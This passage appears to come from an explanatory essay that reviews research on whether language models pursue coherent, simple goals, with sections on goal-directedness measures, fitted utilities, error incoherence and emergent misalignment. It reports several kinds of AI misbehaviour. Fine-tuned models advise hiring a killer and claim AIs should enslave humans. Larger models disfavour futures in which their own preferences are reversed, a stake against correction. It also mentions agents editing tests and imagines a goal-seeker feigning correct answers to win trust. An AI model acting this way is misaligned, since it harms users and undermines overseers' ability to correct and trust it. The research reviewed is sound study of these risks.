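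*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a formal measure of how well a goal predicts an agent's behaviour. Roughly, it compares two predictions of the agent's choices. One assumes that the agent pursues the goal to some degree and is otherwise as random as possible, and the other gives every available action the same probability. Suppose the payroll agent has four possible actions at each step. The second prediction gives its actual choice a probability of 1/4, which is a prediction error (log loss) of 2 bits per step. If the prediction based on the goal that the program works gives that choice a probability of 1/2 each time, the error is 1 bit, so the goal reduces the error by 1 bit per step. A goal about something the agent can't influence scores zero.

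Shah points out that every policy maximizes some utility function over input-output histories, so a measure like MEG would be useless if the goal could be about anything. MEG avoids this by letting researchers restrict the goal to variables that exclude the agent's own actions, such as world states, so that it describes the agent by outcomes. Its developers have tried it only in small experiments so far, though they hope to apply it to goals over a network's internal activity. MEG covers only the second term of the total above, so a high score means that a goal predicts behaviour well, but the goal may still be very long.

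### Choices between described outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted utility functions to the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and showed them to each model in pairs. They presented the two descriptions as observations about the state of the world and asked which implied state the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They showed each pair in both orders and usually repeated each prompt ten times.

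They assumed that the value a model gives to an outcome x varies between answers, with average μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The model should then prefer x to y with probability

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The researchers fitted the averages and variances to some of the choices and used them to predict others. This describes a model by outcomes, although the model receives only text and outputs only a letter.

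The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%.

The study also included gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. This is decomposability over possible worlds, one of the properties Ngo expects simple goals to have, so the result is some evidence for his view. But it is not evidence about whether a goal adds up value over small volumes of space, the property that leads to squiggles.

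### Why a consistent goal can still be long

Mazeika and colleagues described each model with 1,000 numbers, an average and a variance for each of the 500 outcomes. These descriptions fit larger models better, so recording those models' choices takes fewer bits, but the fitted goal is no shorter.

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so if a model had an arbitrary fixed answer to each pair, recording its answers would take 124,750 bits. If it followed a strict ranking, about 3,770 bits would be enough to specify any possible order. Consistency therefore makes choices much easier to describe. A ranking by the number of squiggles might take only a few hundred bits for a model that already represents squiggles. Ngo's prediction is about the move from an arbitrary ranking to a simple one like this, which a count of cycles can't detect because neither ranking has any.

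The weaker models may have had the simpler goals. When they had no clear preference, they often chose the same letter regardless of the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues treated this as indifference, and averaging over the two orders improved the fit. Indifference between all outcomes is the simplest possible goal, and "always answer A" is one of the shortest possible policies. Larger models have definite preferences over more of the outcomes, which take more bits to describe, whether in terms of world states or inputs and outputs. The weaker models may simply not have understood some of the options, but even then, understanding more gave the larger models more to have preferences about.

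The study does contain a few short formulas that predict many choices. When the outcomes were different quantities of one thing, such as years of healthy life for a particular person, a curve with two numbers often fitted GPT-4o's utilities very closely:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

On this curve, going from 1 to 10 adds as much value as going from 10 to 100. A squiggle maximizer would value each extra squiggle equally, so although this formula is short, its shape doesn't support Ngo's conclusion. The shape may partly reflect the method. The fitted scale depends on how reliably a model picks one option over another, and a model may distinguish 90 from 100 less reliably than 1 from 10.

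The result that comes closest to showing that goals get simpler with capability is from models' choices between $1,000 now and a different sum up to 60 months later. A hyperbolic curve fitted the choices of more capable models better. This curve divides the value of a sum due in n months by 1 + kn, so k is its only parameter. However, the researchers left out models whose choices gave no consistent curve. People also tend to discount the future in this way, so the models may have learned the pattern from human writing.

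A short curve of this kind also doesn't give a fixed ranking of what happens in the world. If k is 1, the model chooses $1,000 now over $1,500 next month, because the curve discounts the later payment to $750. If both payments are a year later, it chooses the $1,500, so its choice between the same two payments changes as they approach.

Other measured preferences look complicated. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Counting every life equally would be a shorter rule than keeping a separate exchange rate for each country. Models' utilities became more alike as capability increased, which resembles the convergence Ngo predicts, but Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. Models that learn from the same text could converge on the same detailed preferences without those preferences becoming simpler.

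Larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their own preferences had reversed. If this carried over to behaviour, it would support the doubt Ngo raises about his own argument, which is that agents may keep their goals complicated by protecting them. The researchers add that the result doesn't show that present models actively resist changes.

### Whether the preferences carry over to other questions

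Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities they fitted to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across different versions of the same questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, changed the labels on the options, and put the questions inside long software-engineering prompts. For at least these two related models, this is good evidence against a common criticism of research that asks language models what they prefer, which is that small changes of wording decide the results. Fitted utilities would mean little if that were true. But in every version, the model had to pick one of two described outcomes.

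In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate a person's preferences in amounts of money. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that a $10 payment would make them indifferent to swapping the two. They concluded that a single utility function can't faithfully summarize the models' answers. These were judgments about somebody else's preferences, so they aren't direct evidence about the models' own goals, but they do show that a model's answers can be inconsistent when the questions require exact amounts.

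A more serious doubt is whether the preferences affect anything besides answers about preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. These answers are still stated choices about imaginary events. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered models, as a reward for good work on realistic tasks, outcomes that the models had ranked highly. They concluded that coherent preferences in choice tests are not evidence that those preferences motivate a model or affect its behaviour elsewhere.

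If the utilities apply only when somebody asks the model to choose, a full description of the model has to include that condition on its inputs. A utility function over outcomes then summarizes one part of an input-output description. This fits the commenter's view better than Ngo's. However, the commenter also expected the map from inputs to outputs to get simpler, and none of these studies measured how long a description of the whole map would be.

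### Systematic and random errors

A model with a stable goal that differs from its task should make systematic errors, because it keeps aiming at the same wrong thing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is systematic. They gave models the same questions at least 30 times, with randomness in how each answer came out, and divided the error into two parts:

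error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". For software repairs, they compared each patch's test results with a perfect result, in which every test passes. If the payroll agent attempts one repair many times and a certain test fails only sometimes, that inconsistency adds to the variance.

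| Attempts that fail the test | Bias² | Variance | Random share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Most of the study describes models by their outputs, which are answers to multiple-choice questions or code. The clearest result is that, in every setting, the random share was larger where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, which could explain some of this. But even among answers to the same question, the longer ones had a larger random share and about the same accuracy.

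Within Qwen3, a family of language models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. The random share of those errors fell with model size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They measured how far from that point the networks ended up, which comes closer to describing a system by outcomes. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers take this to suggest that the networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to follow it steadily over many steps.

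They conclude that advanced systems doing complex tasks are more likely to fail inconsistently than by pursuing a stable wrong goal. One reason for caution is that, for a single test scored this way, the random share rises whenever the model fails less often, as the table shows. A model that fails 10% of the time has a larger random share than one that fails half the time, although its variance is much smaller. This can't explain the results on length, because the longer and shorter attempts scored about the same, but it complicates comparisons between weaker and stronger models.

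A system with a fixed goal can also make random errors. A chess player who always wants to win will still choose different moves in the same difficult position on different days. For open-ended questions about safety, the researchers measured how much the text of the answers varied, and here it matters even more whether we describe the goal in terms of outputs or world states. If the payroll agent fixes the same bug in three different ways, its outputs vary but the program works every time.

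The questions were also unlikely to reveal wrong goals. Most had a known correct answer, and the researchers didn't think the models' training had rewarded the wrong thing on these tasks. They warn that where training does reward the wrong thing, systematic error could dominate as models improve. If an agent always edits the test when it can, little of its error would be random. A squiggle maximizer that wanted people's trust would answer the benchmark questions correctly, so it would add neither random nor systematic error.

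Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning its state changes step by step, and only a vanishingly small fraction of such systems optimize a fixed objective. But systems that play chess well are just as rare, and training produces them. The argument shows that optimizing has to come from training, which Ngo and the commenter both accept.

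The study doesn't measure the length of any goal, so it doesn't support either side on whether goals get simpler. It is evidence against expecting today's kind of model to pursue any goal steadily through a long task. Its models date from 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones, so the trends matter more than the levels.

### From a narrow task to a broad disposition

In experiments on small networks, training favours simple functions, but those functions have nothing to do with goals. A more relevant test would be to train a language model on examples that fit both a narrow disposition and a general one, and see which it learns.

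In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 requests for code. Each request was answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. Rather than learning only to write insecure code, the model also gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of ordinary questions unrelated to code. It advised someone who was tired of her husband to hire a killer, and it claimed that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

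Training on secure code didn't produce the effect. Training on the same insecure code didn't produce it either when the user had asked for that code, for example to teach a class about security. So the flawed code alone is not enough. What the model learns seems to depend on what the examples imply about the intentions of whoever wrote the code.

"Give harmful answers" and "give harmful answers when the request is for code" fit the training examples equally well. The second adds a condition, so it is longer in any language that describes the rest of the two in the same way. If training favours the shorter description, the model should become harmful in general. Ngo's account of training has the same structure, with two goals that produce the same behaviour and a pressure towards simplicity that determines which one the model learns.

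Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Soligo and colleagues had compared the two solutions and found the general one much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. A natural measure of efficiency is the norm, or overall size, of the parameter change needed to reach a given error. A solution is stable if small disturbances to the parameters hardly increase the error. Weight decay favours a small norm, and a stable solution resembles the large regions of parameters that Scherlis and Belrose treat as simple. Both measures concern how easily training can find a solution, which is not the same as the solution's description length.

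Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice and varied the learning schedule, which sets how much each training step adjusts the parameters. No schedule produced a model that fitted the advice equally well and was clearly less harmful elsewhere. But all the runs used the same basic method, and the researchers say the runs may all have reached the same solution.

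The effect grows with capability in some comparisons. Betley and colleagues found hardly any of it in weaker models and a rate of about 50% in GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o. Other researchers found that it rises with model size in the Qwen and Llama families but not in Gemma. This is the best evidence so far for the part of Ngo's argument about training, since stronger models more often extended a narrow lesson into a broad disposition. But a stronger preference for simplicity may not be the cause. Stronger models may just be better at recognizing what insecure code implies about the person who wrote it.

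### Why the general disposition may be easy to learn

The general disposition could be easy to learn because the model already has a concept for it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that harmful fine-tuning activates features that correspond to badly behaved characters. A "toxic persona" feature had an especially strong effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. By strengthening single features, they made well-behaved models give harmful answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

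If so, fine-tuning only has to strengthen something the network learned from human writing. What counts as simple would then depend on the concepts the network already has. This result isn't evidence for squiggles in particular, because the shortcut that training found was a familiar human character.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute how general the new disposition is. They gave fine-tuned models 822 questions from real conversations and had another model rate how harmful each answer was. Before fine-tuning, they had measured how far the network's internal representation of each question was from the average for the training examples. The models gave less harmful answers to questions that were further away, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. When they instead told the original models to act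 evil, the correlation averaged close to zero and varied widely between models.

The researchers also rewrote medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Format changes like these halved the rate of harmful answers on average. They then compared the directions in which different training sets had shifted a model's internal activity. In one model, the directions for bad medical advice and risky financial advice were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. Those for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice even raised its rate of harmful answers, from about 4% to 15%.

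These results don't rule out persona features, since fine-tuning might strengthen them most on inputs that resemble the training examples. But they show that "give harmful answers" is too short a description of what the models learned. To predict the models' answers well, a description must also include how closely a question resembles the training data, which is a fact about the inputs as the network represents them. This fits the commenter's view that training changes a map from inputs to outputs. Li and colleagues tested only fine-tuning in which the model imitates examples, and reinforcement learning might produce something different.

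None of these experiments shows a world-state goal. They measure models' outputs, mostly by rating how harmful single answers are, and don't test whether the answers serve a common purpose. Bad advice about medicine cabinets and praise for AI rule needn't lead towards any one state of the world. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "diffuse, non-goal-directed".

Li and colleagues also added a few random tokens to the end of eight questions, in 200 different ways. The additions hardly changed the meaning, but the harmfulness of the answers to the same question varied by 51 to 74 points out of 100 on average, depending on the model. An agent trying to bring about some state of the world would have no reason to act differently because of a few meaningless characters, unless they confused it about the question.
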